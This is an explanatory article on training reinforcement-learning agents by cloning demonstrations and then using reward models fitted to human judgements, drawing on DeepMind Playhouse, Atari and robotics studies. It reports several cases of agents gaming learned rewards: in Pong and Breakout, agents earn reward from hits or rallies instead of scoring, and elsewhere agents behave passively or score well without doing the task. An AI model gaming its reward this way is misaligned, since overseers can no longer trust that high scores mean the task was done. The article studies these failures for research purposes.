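# Starting reinforcement-learning agents from imitation and training them on human judgements

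## What does it mean to start from imitation and then train on human judgements?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, the reward, for the results. The reward is easy to define in a board game, where the rules determine who wins, but nobody knows how to define one for tidying a kitchen or answering a question well. People can usually tell good behaviour from bad, so one option is to train the agent on their judgements of what it does. An untrained agent does little that people can usefully judge, so researchers often train it first to copy recordings of people and then use human judgements to improve it further. They have used this two-stage method to train game-playing agents, simulated household robots and language models, such as the summarising system in OpenAI's *Learning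 to summarize with human feedback*.

### Policy, reward and demonstration

For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), a DeepMind group built the Playroom, a simulated room with shelves, furniture and toys, where a virtual robot is given typed instructions such as "put the cup on the shelf". At every time step, the agent receives an observation and returns an action. Here the observation is the robot's camera image and the text of the instruction, and the action might be a step forward, a turn of the gaze or a grab. The Playroom agents acted 15 times a second, so a half-minute task takes 450 actions, many of which are to do nothing. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in it.

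The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it has observed. It is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action, and training changes the network's weights. Reinforcement learning changes them to raise the expected total reward. Later rewards are normally discounted, so a reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is a little below 1. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) sets γ to 0.99 for Atari video games. With that setting, a reward 450 steps away is reduced to about one per cent, so a cup on a shelf can provide only a faint signal to an agent that has not yet found it.

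Even for the cup, someone has to decide what earns the reward. A program with access to the simulator could return 1 when the cup touches a shelf and 0 otherwise, but it would also reward a cup lying on its side or on the wrong shelf. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) discusses a similar request, to set a cup down near the speaker. People can word and satisfy this request in many ways, the cup's colour should make no difference, and "near" has no fixed distance.

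A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, with both the observations and the actions. Behavioural cloning is supervised training of a policy to predict the action that the demonstrator took. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, and real household robots use it too, for instance the one in *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023). Leaving aside the averaging over recordings, the loss that the Playroom's designers minimised in their next study, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), is

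$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, *a<sub>t</sub>* for the person's action at step *t*, and *o*<sub>≤*t*</sub> for everything observed up to then. The loss falls as the network gives more probability to what the person did. No reward appears in it, and the policy need not touch a cup until training is over.

### The stages in order

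The work begins with recording people. In the Playroom, two people shared the room, each through their own screen. One made up an instruction from a short prompt and typed it, and the other carried it out with mouse and keyboard. This produced 610,608 demonstration episodes averaging 55 seconds, or more than 9,000 hours of play. The demonstrations need variety as much as volume. If every recorded cup stood upright on a table, the later stages would have no example of picking one up from the floor or recovering after a drop.

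Cloning trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations. When asked to put the cup on the shelf, an agent with this policy will often walk to a cup and lift it, and will sometimes put it on the shelf. The policy's learned distribution over actions is called the behavioural prior, and later training starts from it.

The cloned policy then acts in the room on new instructions, producing trajectories in which it succeeds, fails or dithers. People watch some of these and judge them, which produces a set of labelled behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person sees two clips of one to two seconds each and says which is better, that they are equal, or that they can't be compared. The raters in the 2022 DeepMind study instead watched one episode at a time and marked the moments when the agent got closer to its goal or further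 from it, making about 14 marks in five minutes. For example, they would mark lifting the cup as positive and dropping it as negative.

Researchers use these labels to train a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict the judgements. It can then assign a reward to any stretch of behaviour, including behaviour that no person has watched. The method would be impractical without this model, because reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, and people cannot judge what may be millions of steps. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is reinforcement learning whose reward comes from such a model. It starts with the cloned network's weights and adjusts them through a large amount of fresh practice, which the reward model scores. If all goes well, the resulting policy gets the cup onto the shelf more often than the clone did.

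Finally, people evaluate the trained agent by giving it instructions it did not see in training and judging whether it carried them out. Ideally, other people attempt the same tasks to provide a human baseline. The reward model's score cannot replace these judgements, because training has pushed that score up whether or not the agent puts more cups on the shelf.

In practice the middle stages usually repeat, because as the policy changes it begins to do things that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the judgements at the beginning, using a synthetic annotator (a program that judges by the true score in place of a human). In the table-tennis game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies.

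### Why one half is not enough

The cloning loss does not favour doing the task better than the demonstrator. If people fumble the cup one time in ten, the loss is lowest for a policy that fumbles it equally often. Clones often do worse than the demonstrator. Hester and colleagues cloned a human player on 42 Atari games, and the clone scored below the player on every one. Part of the reason may be that the player had recorded only three to twelve sessions of each game. In most games, the network also could not perfectly predict the player's choices even on the recordings it had trained on. Hester and colleagues suspect that a person may rely on information missing from the network's input. When they went on to train the agent by reinforcement learning, with the game's score as the reward, it beat the player's best recorded session in 14 games.

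A cloned policy also drifts away from the situations in its recordings. Suppose the robot turns slightly too far and the cup leaves its field of view. The demonstrators rarely lost sight of the cup, so the policy has few examples of what to do next. Its next action is more likely to be wrong, and that action carries it further from anything in the recordings. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations a demonstrator meets can make up to *T*²ε mistakes, on average, over *T* steps acting on its own. With 450 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the policy would average about 0.45 mistakes per episode if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, while the bound allows about 200. Many tasks produce fewer mistakes than this worst case, particularly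 when small mistakes are easy to correct, but some problems reach it, so a low error rate on recordings does not guarantee competent behaviour.

Drift can be corrected without a reward. In the DAgger algorithm of Ross and colleagues, the learner acts, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the learner reached, and the next round of cloning includes these corrections. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's errors, the number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to *T*. However, DAgger needs an expert to be available throughout training, and Hester and colleagues point out that the learner cannot do better than the expert because it is still trained to copy the expert's actions.

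Judgements offer such a route, because recognising a good result takes less skill than producing one. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) make this point about the burden on the human in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. It applies even more strongly when a machine's body is so unlike a person's that nobody can demonstrate with it.

Agents start from demonstrations because learning from human judgements alone would be very slow at first. An agent with random weights spins on the spot and grabs at the air. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* notes that if the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator will watch about a thousand of them before there is a success to approve. At two minutes an attempt, the Playroom's limit, that takes some 33 hours. Comparing failures with one another helps, since one may be better than another, but the same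 study still predicts long stretches early in training without visible progress.

How serious this is depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues started from untrained policies and did well on simulated robots that had to run or hop. The true reward in those tasks was a simple function of distance, position and speed, so a person can generally see a relevant difference between two clumsy attempts, such as one robot falling a little further forward. But if two clips show a robot turning about at random, nowhere near the cup, there is no relevant difference to judge. Atari has games of both sorts, and Ibarz and colleagues got no progress from synthetic comparisons alone in the two games that were hardest to explore.

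### Practice and human time

Claims that imitation makes learning "more efficient" can refer to sample efficiency or label efficiency. Sample efficiency is how much performance the agent gains per unit of practice in the environment. Label efficiency is how much it gains per human judgement, or per hour of human work.

An agent can need far more practice than human judging. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play to train an agent to drive level with other cars in the racing game Enduro. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on other tasks, and at that pace the judging would take between one and two hours. The play comes to about 18 hours at 60 frames a second, but a simulator can run it unattended. Across their experiments, people judged less than one per cent of what the agents did. In a simulator, then, human time is usually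 the main concern. With a physical robot, practice is a concern too, because mistakes have real consequences and nothing runs faster than real time.

The amount of practice that demonstrations save an agent is a poor guide to how much judging time they save people. Hester and colleagues found that a learner without demonstrations needed 83 million steps, on average, to catch up with one that had them. That is a large saving of practice, but the reward was the game score rather than human judgements, so the figure has no bearing on judging time. Recording demonstrations also takes human time, so a method that halves the number of judgements but needs thousands of hours of recording may not reduce people's total work unless the same recordings serve for many tasks.

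### From AlphaGo to 2018

Researchers were starting reinforcement learning from imitation well before they added human judgements. The best-known example is AlphaGo, the Go program described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). They first trained a network to imitate expert players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the expert's move in 57.0% of positions held back from training. A second network started from the same weights and played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. But the imitation network worked better for choosing candidate moves in AlphaGo's look-ahead search. Silver and colleagues write that this is presumably because people consider a range of promising moves,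 whereas reinforcement learning settles on the single best one.

A year later, Hester and colleagues trained Atari agents in the same order with far less data, between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded steps per game. They also kept the demonstrations in the training data during reinforcement learning. Both projects depended on a reward that a program could compute, either a win or a score.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed that dependence without using any demonstrations. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents nearly matched ones trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The agents improved on most of them but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Enduro, training on human judgements worked better than training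 on the true score, because the judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In the experiment that drew most notice, a one-legged simulated robot with no programmed reward learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which the researchers themselves supplied in under an hour.

Ibarz and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2018. They trained a policy to imitate the play in the Atari recordings that Hester and colleagues had used, fitted a reward model to comparisons of clips, and then trained the policy further with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's output as the reward. A synthetic annotator supplied the comparisons in most of their runs, and human judges supplied them in a smaller set.

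## How are human judgements turned into a reward?

The reward model has to output a number, but people give judgements such as "the left clip is better". Researchers therefore assume a simple statistical rule for how people choose, and train the reward model to output rewards from which that rule would predict the choices people made.

### Comparing short clips

The standard model of choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length introduction to the method, begins from a hidden strength *p* > 0 for each item. A judge prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*/(*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*). Writing each strength as *e<sup>r</sup>*, so that the score *r* can be any number, gives

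$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that the judge chooses an item depends only on the difference between the two items' scores. If the scores are equal, the judge is equally likely to choose either item. If they differ by 1, the judge chooses the higher-scoring item with probability 0.73, and if they differ by 3, with probability 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting the result.

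Christiano and colleagues applied this model to clips of behaviour, and Ibarz and colleagues used it again for their Atari agents. In the Atari work a clip is 25 agent steps long, about 1.7 seconds. The reward model is an image-processing network that takes the last four frames and outputs a single number, r̂(*o*). A clip's score is the sum of these numbers over its steps, so the predicted probability that a person prefers clip *A* to clip *B* is

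$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{o \in A}\hat r(o) - \sum_{o \in B}\hat r(o)\Big).$$

Nobody scores an individual step. Training has to find step rewards whose sums agree with people's choices over thousands of pairs. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_{(A,B)} \big[\mu_A \ln \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln \hat P(B \succ A)\big],$$

where (μ<sub>A</sub>, μ<sub>B</sub>) is (1, 0) if the person preferred *A*, (0, 1) if they preferred *B*, and (½, ½) if they thought the clips equally good. Suppose the rewards in *A* sum to 2 and those in *B* to 1. If the person chose *A*, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If they chose *B*, it is about 1.31, and training adjusts the network to bring the two sums closer together or reverse their order.

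The formula implies that a judge almost never errs when one clip is far better, but people occasionally press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Both teams therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random and replaced P̂ with 0.9P̂ + 0.05. Half of random answers are right by luck, so this allows for a 5% error rate on the easiest pairs. It also limits what a single comparison can add to the loss to −ln 0.05, or about 3. Without this limit, one mistake on an obvious pair could outweigh many good answers. Ibarz and colleagues found mistakes in 5 to 10% of their human labels, so the 5% allowance was, if anything, slightly low.

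Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because they found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than scores, especially on the simulated robots. They also tested both kinds of label with a synthetic annotator, which doesn't have this human inconsistency. On the robots, training the reward model to predict comparisons still worked much better than training it to predict a clip's true total reward, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

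Clip length is a compromise, because longer clips give the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. In early experiments, people took about as long to judge clips of under a second as to judge clips of one or two seconds.

### Why the rewards need rescaling

Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. If the network added 5 to the reward of every step, the total reward of each clip in a pair would rise by 125 and every predicted choice would stay the same.

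The judgements also do little to determine the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of the clips unchanged and only makes the predictions more confident. If the judgements are consistent, the loss keeps falling as the rewards grow. How large they become depends on how noisy the judges are and on any penalty for large outputs, neither of which has much to do with the task. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained agents in the console game Bleeding Edge and had to add a penalty to stop the scores of the best and worst trajectories from growing too large.

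Deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of its rewards, so Ibarz and colleagues shifted and rescaled the reward model's output every 100,000 agent steps. This gave it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. They found the value of 0.05 by trial. Jelley and colleagues rescaled their reward model's output to lie between 0 and 1, and call this step crucial but often overlooked.

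Rescaling does not recover information missing from the comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to a clip worth 11 or one worth 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if it happens to see other pairs that link these values. In the submarine game Seaquest, the comparisons did not show how much more a player earns by collecting all the divers and surfacing than by shooting enemies. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are rare, so often neither clip in a pair contained any. The synthetic annotator then called the clips equal, and the reward model learned little from the pair.

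### Comparing two moments of one episode

The clips in these studies rarely started from the same state, but the agent had the same goal throughout, such as running forward or scoring points, so judges had some common basis for comparison. Open-ended interaction has no such shared goal, which makes it hard to say which of two episodes went better. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the Playhouse, a simulated house in which people give the agent instructions of their own choosing. In one five-minute episode a person might ask for a row of yellow fruit, and in another they might ask what colour the bed is.

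Developers of language models get round this by giving the model the same text twice and asking people to compare the two responses. In the Playhouse, researchers could do the same by resetting the room and asking a person to repeat the interaction. The DeepMind researchers considered this but noted that physical robots are hard to reset and that long interactions diverge even when they start identically. People could instead rate one episode at a time on a numerical scale, but the choice of scale would be arbitrary.

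The researchers settled on comparing different moments of the same episode. If a rater puts a positive mark between times *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, they assume the rater prefers the state at *t*<sub>2</sub>. A negative mark means the opposite. They call the resulting model the Inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) groups it with reward sketching, in which a person draws a curve of the reward over a video.

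Raters gave positive marks when the agent completed an instruction or made progress towards it, and negative marks when it made a mistake or did something irrelevant. For "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", just entering the bedroom would earn a positive mark, and knocking over other objects would earn a negative one. Raters also marked the agent's spoken answers as right or wrong. They produced 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes. Some episodes showed people working with each other. In others, a person took control when the agent failed, which gave the reward model examples of mistakes followed by corrections.

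The reward model computes a utility, *U*, from everything seen and said in the episode so far. It needs this history because picking up a duck is progress only if somebody asked for one. Write *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> for the utilities at two times in an episode, with *t*<sub>1</sub> before *t*<sub>2</sub>. The loss for the pair depends on the marks between them:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(U_2 - U_1) & \text{if all the marks are positive,}\\ -\ln \sigma(U_1 - U_2) & \text{if all the marks are negative,}\\ C\,(U_2 - U_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks,}\end{cases}$$

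where *C* is a constant that sets the weight of the last case. Pairs with both positive and negative marks between them are left out.

Suppose the utility is 0.2 just before the robot picks up the duck and 1.4 just after, and a rater put a positive mark in between. The model gives that preference a probability of σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77, so the loss is −ln 0.77 ≈ 0.26. Training will still push the utilities apart, but less strongly than if the probability were 0.5. If the mark had been negative, the probability would be 0.23 and the loss about 1.46. With no mark, the loss would be 1.44 × *C*, and training would push the utilities together.

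The term for unmarked intervals keeps the utility constant when nothing notable is happening. Without it, the utility could drift up or down between marks with little penalty, and the agent would receive rewards for behaviour the rater had not marked.

The training data also included deliberate mismatches. For about a third of the episodes, the researchers swapped in an instruction from another episode or replaced something the agent had said, and treated the result as bad behaviour. A network that rewarded any tidy-looking movement regardless of the words would do poorly on these examples.

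### From utility to reward

The model never compares one episode with another, so it has no common zero point for them. Changes in utility within an episode are still meaningful, and the reward at each step is the change in utility from that step to the next:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t).$$

Over an episode of *T* steps, the intermediate utilities cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = \big[U(x_1)-U(x_0)\big] + \big[U(x_2)-U(x_1)\big] + \dots = U(x_T) - U(x_0).$$

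If the utility rises from 0.2 to 1.4 when the robot lifts the duck, falls back to 0.2 when the robot drops it, and rises to 2.0 when the robot puts it on the shelf, the rewards are +1.2, −1.2 and +1.8, a total of 1.8. Dropping the duck and picking it up again adds no net reward, provided the utility returns to the same level each time.

The cancellation is exact only if later rewards count in full. The DeepMind agents used a discount factor γ of 0.96, which halves the weight of a reward after 17 steps. An agent that gains 1.2 by lifting the duck and loses 1.2 by dropping it 17 steps later still comes out about 0.6 ahead after discounting. Discounting therefore favours quick gains over lasting ones, although it also gives the agent a reason to finish sooner.

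On recorded episodes it had not trained on, the reward model gave rewards that rose and fell at sensible moments. When a person asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose as the agent picked up and placed a yellow one and fell when it grabbed a red one. The researchers also replayed an episode with the agent's correct answers replaced by wrong ones. The rewards turned negative, though less negative for plausible mistakes than for nonsense.

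The same study tested a more direct alternative, an autoregressive reward model, which predicts at each step whether a rater would leave a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark, based partly on the previous marks. During reinforcement learning, the model samples one of these outcomes and the agent receives +1, −1 or 0. Agents trained this way did better than the clone but significantly worse than those trained with the Inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model. One possible reason is that the autoregressive model has to learn the exact step at which a rater will click, which is hard because clicks are rare, while the Bradley–Terry model only has to learn that things were better after the click than before it. Sampling also adds noise to a reward that is already rare.

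### Starting the reward model from the clone

Imitation also helps in training the reward model, which has to recognise much of what the policy recognises, such as where the duck is, whether the robot is holding it and what the instruction means. The DeepMind researchers built their reward model from the same components as the agent, added an output for the utility and started its training from the cloned policy's weights. They found that it helped to keep training the reward model to imitate people while it learned from the comparisons. Developers of language-model systems do something similar when they add a small output layer to a trained language model to produce a score.

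Jelley and colleagues tested more directly whether a clone's knowledge helps a reward model. In their task, set in Bleeding Edge, a player runs across an island to one of three jump pads. They cloned an agent from 9,875 hours of human play, trained it further on 300 selected runs, and recorded 2,400 of its attempts. A synthetic annotator ranked attempts that reached the chosen pad above those that reached another pad, and ranked failures last. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher. The researchers then trained the reward model as a small network on top of the agent's internal features, which stayed fixed. With about 100 comparisons, its rankings matched the annotator's on over 90% of pairs from attempts it had not trained on. The researchers estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in less than an hour.

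As a baseline, the researchers trained the same small network on random projections of the images, and it did worse however many comparisons they used. When the chosen pad was the one on the right, its accuracy fell to about 20% as they added comparisons, much worse than guessing. Of the successful runs to that pad, 84% began at the same starting point, and the researchers suspect that the network learned to favour short runs from there instead of runs that reached the pad.

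The test probably overstates how much imitation contributed. The clone's features summarise 32 steps of play, while each random projection covers a single image, so some of the advantage may come from memory. A fairer control would be the same transformer with untrained weights. The annotator also made no mistakes, and the task had only three destinations to tell apart.

Ibarz and colleagues had less success. They expected the policy and the reward model to benefit from shared weights, since both had to learn to interpret images from scratch. In their Atari experiments, training became unstable when they shared weights or copied them from the policy to the reward model. Differences in set-up may explain this. Jelley and colleagues froze the features and finished training the reward model before reinforcement learning began, whereas Ibarz and colleagues retrained theirs after each of 500 rounds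 of practice. The clones that Ibarz and colleagues used had also learned from far less recorded play, so their weights may have been less useful to copy. Freezing may not be essential, as the DeepMind researchers report no such instability after starting from copied weights. Some robot researchers go further and use a single model for both action and reward. *Dream2Reward* (2026) mentions one such model, VLAC.

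### Progress judgements for robots

Recent work on robots also addresses how to judge progress within one attempt. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a signal at the end of a task does not show whether the robot was getting closer, standing still or undoing earlier work.

Progress labels can be based on elapsed time, so that a frame 60% of the way through a successful demonstration gets a label of 0.6. This needs no human judgement beyond the demonstration, but it teaches the reward model that progress always rises with time. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving a cup to a shelf. If the cup slips and falls back onto the table, progress is clearly lower than before the drop, though nobody can say exactly how much lower.

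Their method uses both kinds of information. Clock labels from smooth successes set a scale from 0 to 1, which gives the reward model the fixed units that comparisons alone lack. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol separately marked where other attempts stalled, went backwards or recovered, and people reviewed the disagreements. For a frame recorded while the cup is down, the loss is

$$\big[\,p_t - \min(\bar p_a, \bar p_r) + m\,\big]_+^2,$$

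where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the predicted progress, p̄<sub>a</sub> and p̄<sub>r</sub> are the predictions before the drop and after the recovery, *m* is a margin, and []<sub>+</sub> means that negative values count as zero. If the predictions before and after are 0.60 and 0.65 and the margin is 0.1, a prediction of 0.7 for the fallen cup has a loss of 0.04, and the loss disappears once the prediction is 0.5 or lower. As with the DeepMind marks, the comparison is between moments of one attempt.

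The robot's reward adds γ*p<sub>t+1</sub>* − *p<sub>t</sub>* to the ordinary reward for completing the task. The extra γ makes the intermediate predictions cancel exactly in the discounted sum, leaving only the first and last. Since Nie and colleagues set the last one to zero, the progress term can speed up learning but should not change which behaviour is best, which still depends on the task reward. The Playhouse agents had no task reward, so any error in the utility was an error in their goal.

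After 30 minutes of training on real robots, policies using this reward succeeded 60.0% of the time on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 23.3% for policies using only the task reward. *Robometer* (2026) introduced the strongest rival reward model, which combines frame-by-frame progress with comparisons of whole attempts. Policies using that model succeeded 37.8% of the time. In a separate simulation test, Nie and colleagues started from the same reward model and varied only the further training. Adding comparisons within an attempt to the clock labels led to better policies than adding comparisons between whole attempts. This supports the DeepMind researchers' choice, although the tasks had a programmed reward and the labels came partly from a language model.

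Many robot reward models still seem to track elapsed time. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best could rank finished attempts well enough to pick out good ones. But their moment-by-moment scores matched how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than what the robot had achieved. The model from *RoboReward* (2026), which grades an attempt when it ends, was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting setbacks. Liang and colleagues also point out that any score that simply rises with time would pass a common test, which checks whether later frames of a successful demonstration score higher.

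### What the raters do not see

The DeepMind researchers describe their judgements as local, meaning that the reward model can be trusted only near the behaviour that people have judged. The clone influences the reward as well as the policy, because it determines much of what raters see at first. If the clone never tries to stack two boxes, its episodes contain no marks for stacking. An agent that behaves very differently from what people have judged may also find ways to score well without doing the task.

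The researchers' second worry is that raters may miss long-term consequences. Immediate benefits and harms are easier to mark, and the method treats every mark as equally important. Suppose the shelf is full and the robot must put the duck down to clear a space. If raters have usually marked putting the duck down as a mistake, the utility will fall when the robot does so, and the agent may learn to stand in front of the shelf holding the duck. The discount factor of 0.96 makes this more serious because a reward 100 steps away has less than 2% of its full weight, so the agent will accept almost no loss now for a gain that far ahead. It will make the detour only if the utility already rises when the detour begins, which depends on raters having marked such detours as progress.

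Ibarz and colleagues saw something like this with human judges on Atari. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges marked down clips where the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalize dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball drop and making an easy hit on the restart. These judges saw clips less than two seconds long. The Playhouse raters could move back and forth through a whole episode and check how an action turned out before marking it, which should help with short detours.

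The DeepMind researchers see judging longer interactions as the obvious remedy, but this would make feedback scarcer. A five-minute episode would get one overall judgement instead of separate marks, and the reward model would have to infer which of the agent's actions led to that judgement.

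## Why should imitation make the later learning cheaper?

When an agent is judged only once, at the end of a long episode, it learns little until one of its attempts goes well. Much of the theoretical case for starting from imitation is about how soon that first good attempt comes.

### Finding the first success

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and the agent succeeds only if it gets all 20 right. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or about once in a million attempts. A clone that is right 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12, or about once in eight. At two minutes an attempt, the random policy would take about four years on average to succeed, and the clone about a quarter of an hour.

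The gap is this large because the example assumes that only one sequence of choices works, that the agent cannot undo a mistake, and that the reward comes only at the end. If the agent found out after each choice whether it was right, it could start from random choices and need only about ten failed attempts, even if every mistake ended the attempt. This is because a wrong choice between two options reveals the right one. The Playhouse raters' marks for partial progress bring a task closer to this kind of feedback.

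The example also assumes that the clone's mistakes are independent, so they fall on different steps in different attempts. A clone that always got the same two choices wrong would also be right 90% of the time but would never succeed. Even with independent mistakes, the clone's chances shrink as the task gets longer. With 40 choices, it succeeds about once in 68 attempts, while the random policy succeeds about once in a trillion.

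In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) formalize the argument. They consider learners that usually take the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise take a random one. Using a "combination lock" problem from Koenig and Simmons (1993), they show that if all its estimates start at zero, such a learner can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

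This result does not apply to every learner. An optimistic learner, which favours actions whose results are uncertain, can explore from scratch with an amount of experience that grows only polynomially. But it needs a measure of uncertainty, which Uchendu and colleagues note is hard to get from a neural network that takes images as input. So imitation is partly a substitute for systematic exploration, which nobody knows how to do well in such settings.

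### What cloning alone can reach

The bound of Ross and colleagues, under which mistakes can grow with the square of an episode's length, takes the clone's error rate as given. A later bound, which Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020, starts from the number of demonstrations. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, state it for tabular problems, in which the clone keeps a separate record for each state and copies how often the demonstrator took each action there:

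$$J(\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}) - \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_{\text{clone}})\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{H^2 S \log T}{T}.$$

*J* is a policy's expected total reward, where each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. *H* is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode, and *S* is the number of states. *T* is the number of demonstrated episodes, although in the bound of Ross and colleagues it was the number of steps. 𝔼 is the average over which demonstrations happen to be in the data, and ≲ omits a constant factor.

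A rough count explains most of the formula. The clone has nothing to copy in a state that appears in none of the *T* recordings. At any given step, the chance that the demonstrator would be in such a state is at most about *S*/*T*. This can happen at any of *H* steps, and each time the clone may lose up to *H* points of reward. Multiplying these gives *H*²*S*/*T*, so *S*/*T* replaces the error rate in the earlier bound. If episodes are twice as long, keeping the same bound on lost reward requires roughly four times as many demonstrations.

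A cleverer imitation method would not help much in the worst case. For any method that uses only the demonstrations, there is some task and demonstrator for which the loss is at least of order *H*²*S*/*T*, or of order *H* if that is smaller. Guaranteeing a lower loss requires further information, such as a reward.

For a robot with a camera, *S* is so large that the upper bound guarantees nothing. Clones can still work because a neural network responds similarly to similar images. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding how errors build up than for predicting how many recordings the Playroom needs.

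### Coverage

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the agent has tried, so its results depend on what the agent is likely to try under its starting policy. Coverage is the degree to which a policy gives non-negligible probability to the actions that good behaviour needs. An action with probability *p* takes 1/*p* tries on average to occur once. If the probability is 0.001, that is about 1,000 tries, and a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once takes about 3,000. When several rare actions must follow one another, their probabilities multiply, so a sequence of three actions with probability 0.1 each also takes about 1,000 tries on average.

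A clone can have a high average score despite poor coverage. Suppose nine cups in ten are on a table and the rest are on the floor. One clone shelves every cup from the table but never reaches down, so it succeeds 90% of the time. Another shelves 70% of the table cups and 5% of the floor cups, for an average of 63.5%. If the agent practises only what its policy already does, the first clone will stay at 90%, because no reward can reinforce an action that never occurs. The second clone shelves one floor cup in 20, and rewarding those successes can make them more common, so it can eventually overtake the first.

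The other clone could eventually reach down by acting randomly, but picking up a cup takes many correct actions in a row, which brings back the problem of the 20 choices. Language models have a similar difficulty. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that one reward, VeriFree, produces no learning if the model starts with almost no chance of reaching the reference answer.

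Wagenmaker and colleagues define coverage relative to the demonstrator. A policy π has demonstrator action coverage γ if

$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\,\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}(a \mid s)$$

for every action *a*, in every state *s* and at every step. Finding one of the demonstrator's actions may then take up to 1/γ times as many samples from the policy as from the demonstrator. If people reach down half the time in some situation and γ is 0.01, the clone may do so only once in 200 tries. Wagenmaker and colleagues treat coverage as a prerequisite for improvement rather than a guarantee of it, and prove that standard cloning can lack it. Their definition also concerns only what the demonstrator does, so a policy can meet it and still never try a better action that no demonstrator took.

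### Letting the clone go first

Uchendu and colleagues use the clone mainly to reach useful states, for a practical reason. Many reinforcement-learning methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and cloning a policy does not produce one. When they continued training a competent policy with an untrained critic, the policy got worse.

In jump-start reinforcement learning, the clone stays fixed and controls the first part of each episode, then a learning policy takes over. At first the clone acts almost to the end. For example, it might carry the cup to the shelf, so the learner only has to let go. Once the two together perform well enough, the learner takes over earlier, until it does the whole task. At each stage, it only has to learn a short stretch before it reaches states it can already handle.

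For the theory, Uchendu and colleagues assume that the clone reaches the states that the best policy visits, each at least 1/*C* times as often. It need not act well once it is there. In a tabular problem with *A* actions, a simplified version of the method then learns a policy whose shortfall from the best possible is at most of order

$$\frac{C\,H^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}\,A}{T^{1/2}},$$

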